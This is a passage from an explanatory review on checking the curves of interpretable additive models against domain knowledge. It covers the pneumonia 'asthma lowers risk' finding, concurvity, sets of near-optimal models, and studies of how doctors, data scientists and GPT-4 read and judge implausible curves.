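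This is better evidence than most explanations of odd curves have, because the data include the treatment. But it doesn't test the explanation, since a plot of treatment against creatinine doesn't show that the treated patients were the ones who survived. The curves also match only partly, because renal replacement first rises at a creatinine of 3, where the risk is reaching its peak rather than falling.

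The size of the creatinine effect is also puzzling. The paper concludes that treatment has brought the risk of patients with severely raised creatinine below that of patients with healthy levels. Treating failing kidneys might bring the risk back towards normal, but it is harder to see why it would lower the risk further, unless the extra monitoring helps in other ways. Part of the explanation may be that people on long-term dialysis have permanently high creatinine and sometimes enter intensive care for less serious reasons than patients whose kidneys have just failed. Similarly, doctors sometimes raise sodium on purpose to reduce brain swelling, which could put a group of very ill patients near the sodium peak. Refitting the model without these two groups would show how much they contribute.

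A jump at a round number often reflects human decisions. Caruana said in a 2022 talk that such jumps are "almost always" due to human, social or policy effects. The intensive-care curve for systolic blood pressure looks like an example. Chang and colleagues found dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225 in the tree-based models and attributed them to doctors' treatment thresholds.

In the same paper, the team also replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones drawn from a spline model, so that the true effect of blood pressure was smooth. The tree-based models still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So at least some of the apparent threshold effect may come from the algorithm and the distribution of blood pressure readings. Any reviewer can repeat this check by simulating outcomes from a smooth curve and refitting the model. If a jump regularly reappears in the simulated data, it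 shouldn't be treated as evidence of how doctors behave.

Stronger evidence would come from a change in practice. If a hospital moves its threshold from 150 to 140, a jump caused by treatment should move too, but one caused by biology should not. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues make a looser comparison of this kind across the three generations of records. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have faded over time, as has a steep rise at BUN levels between 20 and 35, but a jump at age 80 remains. They attribute the improvements to better clinical practice. However, the study uses 76,540 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV and only 24,509 from MIMIC-II, and more data would also tend to smooth away jumps that were partly noise. The three datasets also cover overlapping periods, so they aren't fully independent.

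Differences between groups of patients can help in the same way. In the pneumonia data, the change in risk at a BUN of 40 is sharper for men than for women, whose risk rises continuously from 30 to 50. The team infers that doctors followed the threshold more closely for men. The difference has no obvious biological explanation, but the study identifies treatments only in MIMIC-IV, so this inference is based on the shapes of the two curves.

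The researchers acknowledge that patients in intensive care may not resemble patients elsewhere, that the simulated treatment decisions are much simpler than real ones, and that some of the jumps may reflect sparse data. They say that establishing a causal link between thresholds and deaths will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the decision.

### When the expectation is wrong

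Sometimes a curve contradicts the reviewer's expectation because the expectation is wrong. GPT-4's list of surprises for the pneumonia model included the fall in risk of death as systolic blood pressure rises. The reason given was that high blood pressure is a health risk. That reasoning suits long-term outcomes, because high blood pressure causes harm mainly over years, through strokes and heart disease. In a patient with a severe infection, the immediate danger is low pressure, which can mean that the circulation is failing.

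A misleading column name can have the same effect. Caruana and colleagues were surprised that a "history of chest pain" lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected that such patients receive earlier and more aggressive care. But Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, who used the same 46 features, list this one as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that is a common symptom of pneumonia. Someone who reads the column as a sign of heart trouble will expect a higher risk, while someone who reads it as a pneumonia symptom might expect a lower one, since pain sends people to a doctor early and the frailest patients may be too confused to report it.

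A reviewer should start by rereading the column's definition, because this takes little time. The reviewer should question the expectation itself last, because "perhaps the experts are wrong" can explain away any curve. That explanation deserves weight if the other causes don't account for the curve and the same shape appears in data from other places where people recorded, selected and treated patients differently. A reviewer who then changes the expectation also needs fresh data to test the new one.

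### The asthma rule

The best-known contradiction of this kind comes from the pneumonia data. In the mid-1990s, a project led from the University of Pittsburgh set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The average cost of treating a patient in hospital was 18 to 28 times the cost of treating one at home, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005).

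The researchers trained many kinds of model to predict death. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of them, a program that learned if-then rules. One rule was that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients in the low-risk group to die. One set of rules met this standard while placing 35% of the test patients in the group. But all of those patients had been treated in hospital, so the 1% was their death rate with hospital care.

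Asthma was among the features, although the two example rules in that paper concern age, oxygen and blood pressure. The story of the asthma rule comes from later accounts by Caruana, who had worked on the project's neural networks. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Once they reach a hospital, doctors treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. The doctors reasoned that this care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

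The neural network was the most accurate model, and the researchers assumed that it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew they could repair this by retraining the network without the asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthma patient as having died, though relabeling would have confused receiving care with dying. They worried more about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home, and nobody would know. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

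Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the same patients and found the pattern again. They proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain, which the earlier researchers had not noticed. They recommended investigating those two effects further before changing either term.

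The effect is moderate. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues estimate that a history of asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, which would reduce an average patient's risk from 10.9% to 8.9%. They estimate that chest pain lowers the odds by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%. They report that these results hold across the types of model they used, so a quirk of one algorithm is unlikely to be the cause.

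The explanation for the pattern has been tested much less than the pattern itself. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care, whereas Caruana's 2017 account says "probably". Neither gives the share of asthma patients who went to intensive care or how soon they arrived compared with other patients. The model can't be used to check the explanation because its 46 features include neither piece of information. Experienced doctors inferred the explanation after they had seen the result.

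Working through the possible causes turns up several rivals to it:

- **Recording.** The database made no distinction between a patient without asthma and a patient whose record did not mention it. People who arrive too ill to give a medical history could therefore count as not having asthma, which would make the comparison group look worse.
- **Other features.** The model includes the patient's number of diseases, and asthma is one of the ten that count. With that number held fixed, the asthma term compares a patient who has asthma with one who has some other disease instead. Adding asthma to an otherwise healthy patient also moves them up the curve for the number of diseases, which is lowest at zero. The asthma term alone therefore overstates how much the model lowers that patient's risk.
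- **Selection.** The data contain only hospital patients. If doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia, asthma would look protective even if hospital care made no difference, as in the invented example above.
- **A wrong expectation.** The belief that asthma makes pneumonia more deadly also comes from the doctors' judgement, and these accounts offer no data from untreated patients to support it.

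None of these shows that the doctors were wrong, and more than one cause may be at work. A direct test would be to compare how quickly patients with and without asthma reached care and how often they went to intensive care, then check whether the asthma effect shrinks after adjusting for both. This would be imperfect because doctors also send the sickest patients to intensive care. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would settle the question, but Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. Caruana makes the same point about asthma in the slides for *Transparent ML* (2017). The 1997 paper suggests randomising the doctors instead, so that only some see the model's advice, and comparing their patients' outcomes.

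The project's next dataset was better suited to the problem. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used records of 2,287 patients from five medical institutions, including people treated at home. They also predicted a broader outcome, which covered death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. This outcome partly corrects for successful treatment. An asthma patient who survives respiratory failure because of intensive care is counted as having a bad outcome, whereas the earlier data would have recorded only that the patient survived. The researchers explained that they made the change because doctors consider more than the risk of death when deciding where to treat somebody.

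For admission decisions, it is reasonable to remove asthma's protective effect from the model even while the cause of that effect is uncertain. If treatment or selection explains the pattern, a model that scores asthma as protective could lead a hospital to send home patients who need admission. If asthma really is harmless, a model that ignores it will lead to some unnecessary admissions, which is a much less serious mistake. However, the curve can't show what asthma does to pneumonia patients.

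The records show how often patients died under the care they received. The danger comes from using the model to predict deaths under different care. An insurer that expects the same care to continue can use the predictions as they are. The Pittsburgh project aimed to change the care, so it had to assume that a patient with a very low risk in hospital "would also have a very low probability of death if treated at home", as Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues put it. The asthma rule calls that assumption into question.

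The same applies to creatinine and sodium. In the invented creatinine example, a patient at 6 mg/dL has a recorded risk of 11%, compared with 14% for a patient at 3 mg/dL. A hospital that prioritized patients with the highest predicted risk for kidney treatment would pass over the patient at 6, whose risk without treatment is 30%. A model trained on the hospital's later records would have a more sensible curve, but only because those records would include the patients who had died without treatment.

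## Equally accurate models whose curves differ

If a reviewer expects race to have no effect in a model that predicts reoffending, and the race curve is flat, that agreement may result only from how the model was fitted. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features for each. One model showed almost no effect of race, while a spline and a fused lasso model (FLAM) both showed one. On the same ranking measure as before, where 50 is guessing, the three scored 74.5, 74.3 and 74.2, and each score varied by about 1.5 points between runs. The spline and FLAM also differ from each other, since the spline's risk curve rises steeply with time spent in jail and FLAM's is flat.

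The model with the flat race curve was a "best-first" variant of the EBM. A standard EBM updates the race curve in every round of training, but the variant always picks the feature that reduces the error most. If other features carry much of the same information as race, the variant can fit that information through them before it ever picks race. The standard EBM, which scored 74.3, showed a much larger racial effect. Refitting it without the race feature raised its average loss by only 0.1%, so accuracy is little help in deciding which curve is right.

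The team argues that a model that doesn't use race can hide bias and serve small groups badly. The best-first variant's loss was 6.5% higher than the standard EBM's for Asian defendants, compared with 0.5% higher overall. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and for the 11 Native American defendants its loss was 2.3% lower. An algorithm that spreads effects evenly makes the opposite mistake possible, because it will give a curve to a harmless feature that is merely correlated with a harmful one.

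### How an effect moves between features

The underlying problem is concurvity. It exists when the other features can closely reproduce some function h_i of feature i:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j)$$

One can then add any multiple Δ of h_i to one curve and take the matching amounts away from the others, as Zhang and colleagues set out:

$$\sum_j f_j(x_j) \approx \left[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\right] + \sum_{j \ne i} \left[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\right]$$

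Centring cannot undo this, because the shift changes the curves' shapes as well as their heights.

Take two features, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. In one model each has a straight-line effect with a slope of 0.3. Setting Δ to −0.5 gives a second model:

$$0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 \quad\rightarrow\quad -0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$$

The first feature now appears to lower the outcome. Somebody with a value of 2 on both features gets 1.2 from either model. Predictions differ only for people whose two values differ, and a gap of 0.1 between the values changes the prediction by just 0.05. If the first model is the true one, changing the slopes by d₁ and d₂ raises the mean squared error by

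$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2\rho\, d_1 d_2$$

where ρ is the correlation. Here that comes to 0.025. If the unexplained variation has a variance of 1, the error rises by 2.5%, and with a correlation of 0.99 it would rise by only 0.5%.

Correlations between features do not always reveal the problem. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) built a dataset in which the first feature was a random number Z, spread evenly around zero, and the second was its absolute value |Z|. The two features have a correlation of zero, but an additive model can learn a V-shaped curve for the first, which makes their contributions identical. The neural additive model they trained behaved similarly, and its two contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

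Spline software offers a better measure. R Documentation's *concurvity* page, for the package mgcv, describes splitting a curve f into a part g that the other terms could reproduce and a remainder that they could not. The index is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert f \rVert^2}$$

with both parts evaluated at the observed data. It runs from 0, no problem, to 1, where the data cannot separate the curve from the others at all. Course slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, explain that the "observed" version uses the fitted curve, while the "worst" version finds the highest value that any curve of that type could reach. The worst version suits this check better, since the fitted curve may itself be an accident.

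Zhang and colleagues show what concurvity does to the choice of features. They simulated seven features, and an outcome that depends directly on three of them:

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}$$

X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise, so X₅³ is close to X₃⁶. Neural additive models were trained on different sets of features, with five random seeds for each set. The typical error was 0.528 with the three features in the formula and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅. Both are near the best possible result, since the noise in the target alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gap between them is about as large as the variation from seed to seed.

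A reviewer would judge the two models differently. One has a curve for X₅ and none for X₃, and the other has the reverse. The curves' shapes also differ, because a sixth power stays flat for longer than a cube before it climbs. Only the first model contains the direct causes, although X₃ affects the outcome through X₅. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick neither model, because a model with all seven features had the lowest error, 0.521.

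### What a penalty on concurvity fixes

Siems and colleagues propose discouraging concurvity during training. They add a penalty to the model's loss, equal to a constant times the average correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\text{Corr}\left(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\right)\right|$$

where p is the number of features. They tested it on Californian house prices with 60 random seeds. Without the penalty, the curves for a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both curves were nearly flat, and the curve for income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed. The average correlation fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical prediction error rose by about 10%.

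The penalty is good at removing large effects that exist only to cancel each other, but it does not identify which of two correlated features matters. When the team made two features identical, the penalised model relied on one or the other, depending on the random starting point. When the correlation was 0.9, it relied on the true cause more often, but not always. In the housing data, the importance of latitude and longitude fell into two clusters across the seeds, and the same happened with bedrooms and households. Someone who fitted only one penalised model would see tidy effects and miss this variation.

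The penalty also pushes the model away from the truth when two correlated features both matter, because their true contributions are then correlated too. Uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to data from their min(x₁, x₂) example, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. The contributions became less correlated as the penalty grew, but they remained nonlinearly related, and it was still hard to tell what either feature did. R is also an average over pairs, so it can hide a single bad one. In a model with 1,035 pairs, like the pneumonia model, two perfectly correlated curves add less than 0.001 to R.

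### Which algorithms recover known curves

Simulated data can show which algorithms tend to find the right curves when accuracy can't identify them. Chang and colleagues first compared the algorithms on ten real datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They then replaced the real outcomes in six of these datasets with outcomes simulated from each of five additive models, including the spline model behind the blood-pressure check. This gave 30 datasets with known curves.

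Each algorithm did best on data from its own kind of model, so the team rated each one by its lowest score in a group of five simulated datasets. On each dataset, the algorithm whose curves came closest to the truth scored 100 and the one whose curves were furthest from it scored 0.

| Algorithm | Average accuracy, ten real datasets | Worst-case recovery of known curves |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 86.4 | 53.8 |
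| XGBoost, one split per tree | 86.6 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 86.6 | 38.1 |
| Spline | 86.5 | 35.1 |
| Best-first EBM | 86.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 20.3 |

The first four algorithms' accuracy scores are within 0.2 points of each other, but their recovery scores span almost 19 points. Recovery also varies a lot between datasets. On the pneumonia data, FLAM scored 64.4 and the spline 3.6, but on the intensive-care data the spline scored 72.7, higher than both FLAM and the EBM. On a breast cancer dataset with only 569 patients, the EBM scored 0. High accuracy was a less reliable guide to good curves for the spline than for the other algorithms, especially when the true curves were jumpy.

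The paper recommends tree-based models, with the EBM narrowly ahead of XGBoost. That ranking adds up six criteria, including accuracy and how many features a model uses. On the two criteria most relevant to whether the curves are right, XGBoost and FLAM took the top places, and the EBM tied with the spline. The paper therefore supports fitting tree-based models, but only weakly supports trusting an EBM's curves over FLAM's.

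Later benchmarks have mostly revised the accuracy ranking. Salvadé and Hillel compared seven additive models on 11 datasets and found that the most accurate were the EBM, a piecewise-linear method called APLR, and their own method. Their spline results need caution, because the spline was probably fitted badly on at least one dataset. Its squared error in predicting concrete strength was 113.0, about the same as linear regression's 112.9, while the EBM's was 28.2. *Rethinking GA2Ms* reports a much better result for splines. Its spline model with interactions ranked in the top third of about 30 methods across 300 datasets. It also lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, when the test cases came from a region missing from the training data.

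The same paper summarises *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that found additive models competitive with black-box methods on 20 datasets. The benchmark also scored interpretability by properties such as smoothness and sparsity, but a smooth curve can still be wrong. *neuralGAM* (2025) compares fitted curves with known ones in a small simulation with three features. Neural networks and splines both found the overall patterns, and the networks came closer to the known curves for two of the three features. The evidence on whether models recover known curves therefore still comes mainly from the 2021 simulations, whose "true" curves all came from additive models without interactions.

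### Searching the set of near-optimal models

One can try to describe every additive model that fits almost as well as the best one, rather than comparing a handful of algorithms. These models are called the Rashomon set. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a way to approximate this set for models whose curves are made of steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still uses their method as its example for additive models.

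Let ω be the list of all the step heights in a model, and L(ω) its loss, which includes penalties for large and numerous steps. The set contains every model with

$$L(\omega) \le \theta$$

and in the experiments θ was usually 1.01 times the lowest possible loss L\*. For fixed cut points, the loss around the best model ω\* is shaped like a bowl:

$$L(\omega) \approx L^* + \tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \omega^*)^T H (\omega - \omega^*)$$

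The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Requiring this to stay below θ gives an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse:

$$(\omega - \omega^*)^T Q\, (\omega - \omega^*) \le 1, \qquad Q = \frac{H}{2(\theta - L^*)}$$

The algorithm starts from this ellipsoid, then adjusts its centre and shape to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set.

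Concurvity makes the ellipsoid long and thin. In the earlier example with two slopes of 0.3, a tolerance of 1% allows either slope to lie anywhere from −0.02 to 0.62. Their sum can only vary from 0.50 to 0.70. The data determine the combined effect quite well and leave its division between the features open. For any contrast in a model of steps, the range across the ellipsoid is

$$c^T\omega_c \pm \sqrt{c^T Q^{-1} c}$$

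where ω_c is the centre, and c has +1 for the step that contains b, −1 for the step that contains a, and 0 elsewhere. If the whole range is positive, every model in the ellipsoid has the expected direction.

To look for an expected shape, such as a rising curve, the program searches the models with that shape for the one closest to the ellipsoid's centre. If that model lies inside the ellipsoid, it is a near-optimal model with the expected shape. The program can also take a curve an expert has drawn and find the nearest model inside the ellipsoid.

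Zhong and colleagues demonstrate both searches on a model that predicts diabetes. Its blood-pressure curve generally falls, but jumps up at about 60. They asked for a curve that falls throughout, and the search found one in 0.04 seconds, mainly by raising the step to the left of the jump. Then they tried two redrawings that removed the jump, one by raising the left step and the other by joining the curve to it. Neither was in the set, and the closest models in the set still had a small jump. A drawing can fail even when a curve of the same general shape would pass, because it fixes every height, while a request for a falling curve leaves the exact heights free.

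The example also shows why finding a shape in the set is not evidence for it. High blood pressure and diabetes tend to occur together, so most doctors would have asked for a rising curve. A reviewer should also search for the opposite of the expected shape. If both are in the set, the data don't determine the direction, and whether the original model matches the expected shape is weak evidence either way.

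Sampling models from the ellipsoid gives a rough idea of how common a feature of a curve is. The intensive-care model's P/F ratio curve has a deep dip at around 330. Of 10,000 sampled models, 7,012 also jumped downwards there, but some of the others jumped upwards. That step contained only 0.012% of the data, about three stays if the dataset had the usual 24,500, so its height hardly affected the loss. This is too little data for the step to include the large group of filled-in values at 332. The 70% estimates the share of models in the ellipsoid that jump downwards, not the probability that the dip is real.

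For 10,000 cases with an average loss of 0.4 each, a tolerance of 1% allows the total loss to rise by 40. Leaving the penalties aside, the best model then assigns the observed outcomes a probability e⁴⁰ times as high as a model at the edge of the set does. The two models may be equally useful for prediction, but the data provide clearly stronger evidence for the best one. Reporting the smallest increase in loss at which the expected shape appears is therefore more informative than reporting only whether it appears at 1%.

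### Counting how often an expectation holds

Finding the first ellipsoid took 5 to 18 minutes on three of the datasets, and the method needs specialised code. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) considers such times acceptable and argues that experts should be able to explore the whole set. Reviewers can get much of the benefit by refitting ordinary models, if they vary the right things.

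Changing the random seed is the easiest variation and often the least informative. It can reveal a lot in ordinary boosted trees, where each tree has to choose between correlated features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that a new seed can swap the importance of such features with little change in accuracy. A standard EBM cycles through the features in tiny steps, so it will give two identical features about half of the effect each, whatever the seed. Its refits agree because they all divide the effect by the same rule. Resampling the data has a similar limitation. Zhong and colleagues tried to map the set of near-optimal models with EBMs fitted to bootstrap samples and found the models too alike. Such refits address Fang and colleagues' question of how much the model would change with a new dataset, but they can miss very different models that fit the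 present dataset almost as well.

Varying the settings of one algorithm also covers only part of the range. In a small regression example in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), changing the strength and type of a penalty reached only some of the near-optimal models. The refits should therefore include several algorithms and several sets of features:

1. Before fitting, fix the expectations, their margins and a tolerance for accuracy, such as a held-out loss within 1% of the best model's.
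2. Fit an EBM, XGBoost with one split per tree, FLAM and a spline, tuning each separately, with about 20 seeds or resamples for each.
3. For every feature with high concurvity, find the features that can reproduce it. Refit without each of these in turn, and then without the feature itself.
4. Discard models that miss the accuracy tolerance.
5. Count how often each expectation holds, separately for each algorithm and each set of features.

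An invented result for a model of hospital deaths shows why the counts should stay separate. BUN and creatinine both measure kidney function, so they tend to rise together. Each entry is the number of refits, out of 20, in which the expectation holds.

| Expectation | EBM | XGBoost | FLAM | Spline | EBM without creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is higher at age 80 than at 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
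| Risk is higher at a BUN of 60 than at 20 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| Risk is higher when BUN and creatinine are both high | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Not applicable |

The expectation about age holds everywhere. A reviewer who had used only the EBM would have concluded the same about BUN, but the other algorithms often assign BUN's effect to creatinine. Pooling all the refits would give BUN 71 out of 100, but that number depends mostly on how many EBMs the reviewer chose to run. The 20 in the last column does not support an effect of BUN alone, because BUN takes over creatinine's effect when creatinine is left out of the model.

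The third row adds the two features' contrasts and tests the sum. For correlated features, this is often the better expectation to write down, because the sum is stable when the separate curves are not. It may also be closer to what the expert knows, since experts usually know that failing kidneys are dangerous rather than that high BUN is dangerous at a fixed level of creatinine.

When only some of the equally accurate models match domain knowledge, it would be a mistake to settle the question by picking one that does. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) looks at choosing among equally accurate additive models to suit the individual user, with bicycle rentals as an example. That may help people read a model, but in a check against domain knowledge, choosing this way would guarantee agreement. If the separate effect of BUN matters for a decision, the reviewer needs more patients whose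 BUN and creatinine diverge, such as those with dehydration, which often raises BUN much more than creatinine. The competing models make different predictions for these patients, so the patients' outcomes can show which model is wrong.

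## How well experts and language models spot implausible effects

A reviewer can fit twenty models and count how often each expectation holds, but someone still has to look at the curves and recognise any that make no sense. This requires reading a curve correctly and then judging whether the effect it shows is credible. Researchers have tested doctors, data scientists and language models on both tasks, and all of them were better at reading the curves than at judging whether the effects were credible.

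### Doctors can read the curves but disagree about them

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues showed twelve doctors a ten-minute video about additive models and then eight plots from a model of deaths in intensive care. The doctors worked in anaesthesiology and intensive care at University Hospital Münster in Germany, and ranged from residents to specialists. Four plots were curves for one feature and four were heat maps for two features. A machine-learning researcher and two doctors chose the plots so that half agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

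The twelve doctors first read values off the plots and got 91% of 192 readings right. Most of their mistakes were rounding errors or slips such as reading the neighbouring step. They then answered yes-or-no questions about each plot, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 has a lower risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% of 360 right. Guessing would get about half right, so 83% is the score expected if they knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. The doctors also rated how certain they were that they understood each plot. Their median rating was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

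The doctors also said whether they would include each plot in a model for predicting deaths. Their answers agreed about as much as chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

The paper describes this as disagreement about which plots contradict medical knowledge, but the questionnaire asked only whether to include each plot in the model. The researchers think the doctors applied different standards. Some accepted most plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched what they knew. Two doctors could therefore agree that a curve was wrong and still give different answers. The researchers also left histograms and confidence intervals out of the plots for simplicity, so the doctors couldn't see where there was little data. A better questionnaire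 would include both and ask separately whether a curve contradicts medical knowledge and whether it should stay in the model.

### What a clinical team removed from a readmission model

Doctors at the same hospital later reviewed an entire model. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, trained an EBM on 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. About 6% of them did. The model had 80 curves and five heat maps.

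Three people reviewed the model: a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician who ran the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They agreed on four kinds of problem to look for before they started, then discussed each plot. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per plot.

| Problem | Plots with the problem | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unequal care | 0 | 0 |
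| Contains an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |
| At least one of these | 33 | 18 |

The team kept seven plots that it had labelled as contradicting medical knowledge. Most plots had at least a slight problem, so the team removed a plot only when the problem was clear and affected many patients.

Five of the removed curves were for partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. One of them showed a lower risk for patients whose highest reading was between about 82 and 115 seconds. The histograms showed that the readings had changed in 2019, when the hospital began measuring clotting time differently. The dip came from the old way of testing heart-surgery patients and would not apply to future patients. The model had learned its training data correctly, and finding the problem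 required knowledge of how the hospital took the measurement rather than of how blood clots.

Another curve, for haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), directly contradicted medical knowledge. Doctors expect risk to rise as haematocrit falls, but the curve showed a higher risk between about 25% and 28.5% than on either side. The paper presents this curve as removed, but its full list of plots marks it as kept.

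The team removed all five heat maps, although they were the model's five most important terms. One combined age with how much a patient's acid balance had varied over three days. The physicians could read it but couldn't work out what it meant for a patient.

The predictions improved because the team dropped the heat maps, which had made the model worse, though the researchers credit the inspection. On the ranking measure, where guessing scores 50, the model scored 68.1 with its 80 curves alone and 64.6 with the heat maps added. It scored 68.0 after the team removed the heat maps and 13 of the curves. On the researchers' preferred measure, which focuses on finding the few patients who return, it scored 0.130 with all 80 curves and 0.119 with the remaining 67. That drop is smaller than the variation between splits of the data.

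The team's notes suggest that other reviewers might have made different choices. Its members tended to explain curves without clear evidence. They also found it harder to justify removing a plot they didn't understand, and trusted that the algorithm had found something real. They kept an age curve whose peak at 60 has no obvious explanation. The researchers expect agreement between reviewers to be low, but they didn't have a second team review the same plots. The team found no plot that reproduced unequal care, but automatic feature selection had already dropped sex from the model.

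### Data scientists and a false spike

The Münster studies can't show how many faults the doctors missed, because nobody had a complete list. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors. Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), using 1994 US census data and a model that predicts who earned more than $50,000. They changed the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This created a spike in predicted income at 38, much like the dips that filled-in values cause in hospital data.

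Eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company took part. Six explored an EBM's curves, and five explored SHAP plots of a different model with similar accuracy. All were asked about the relationship between age and income, but only four noticed anything odd, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

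The researchers then surveyed 197 practitioners and showed about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This half was less confident that the model was reasonable, and those in it who saw the additive model were more sceptical than those who saw SHAP plots. But this half rated the model about as ready for use as the others did, and few people in either group mentioned being suspicious. Across the whole survey, only about a third gave the model a neutral or low rating for readiness.

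People with the additive model's plots answered more factual questions correctly than people with SHAP plots. But only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain what the vertical axis of a single-feature plot measured, and almost half didn't understand it at all. Someone checking a plot for implausible effects can't tell a trivial bump from a dangerous one without knowing what the heights mean.

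Access to plots may make people less careful. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, used the same false ages in an experiment with 119 practitioners, who answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The group with no explanation tools, which had to find or write its own code, took an average of 19.7 minutes and got 59% of the answers right. The group with an EBM's plots took an average of 3.9 minutes and got 44% right. Groups with SHAP plots or interactive dashboards got 41% to 42% right.

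These scores are worse than they look, because two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so choosing at random would have scored 40%. The people with plots mostly picked plausible options, often whichever one stood out in the plot, and many of those were wrong. The researchers explain this by saying that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Writing down an expectation first might counteract this by making people think before they see the plot, but neither experiment tested that.

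### GPT-4 and curves written as text

A language model can go through hundreds of curves. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2023, in the same paper that contains the misread probability discussed earlier. A program writes out each step of an EBM's curve as an interval with a height and error bounds. GPT-4 received one curve at a time, with a description of the dataset and an instruction to watch for anything abnormal. It summarised each curve, and a final prompt turned the summaries into a ranked list of surprises. The curves had to be sent separately because the whole pneumonia model came to 43,592 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4 could handle only about 32,000 at once. The longest curve took 2,345 tokens.

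In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 and its predecessor could read curves written as text. They used 31 curves from several datasets, and added upside-down copies for the second task below.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height at a given value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
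| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also described 9 of the 50 non-monotonic curves as monotonic. The researchers call most of these "honest mistakes", because the curves were almost monotonic. But these errors are serious in a plausibility check, because a reviewer wants to catch curves that rise nearly everywhere and then drop, like the pneumonia age curve. A short program can do all three tasks without errors.

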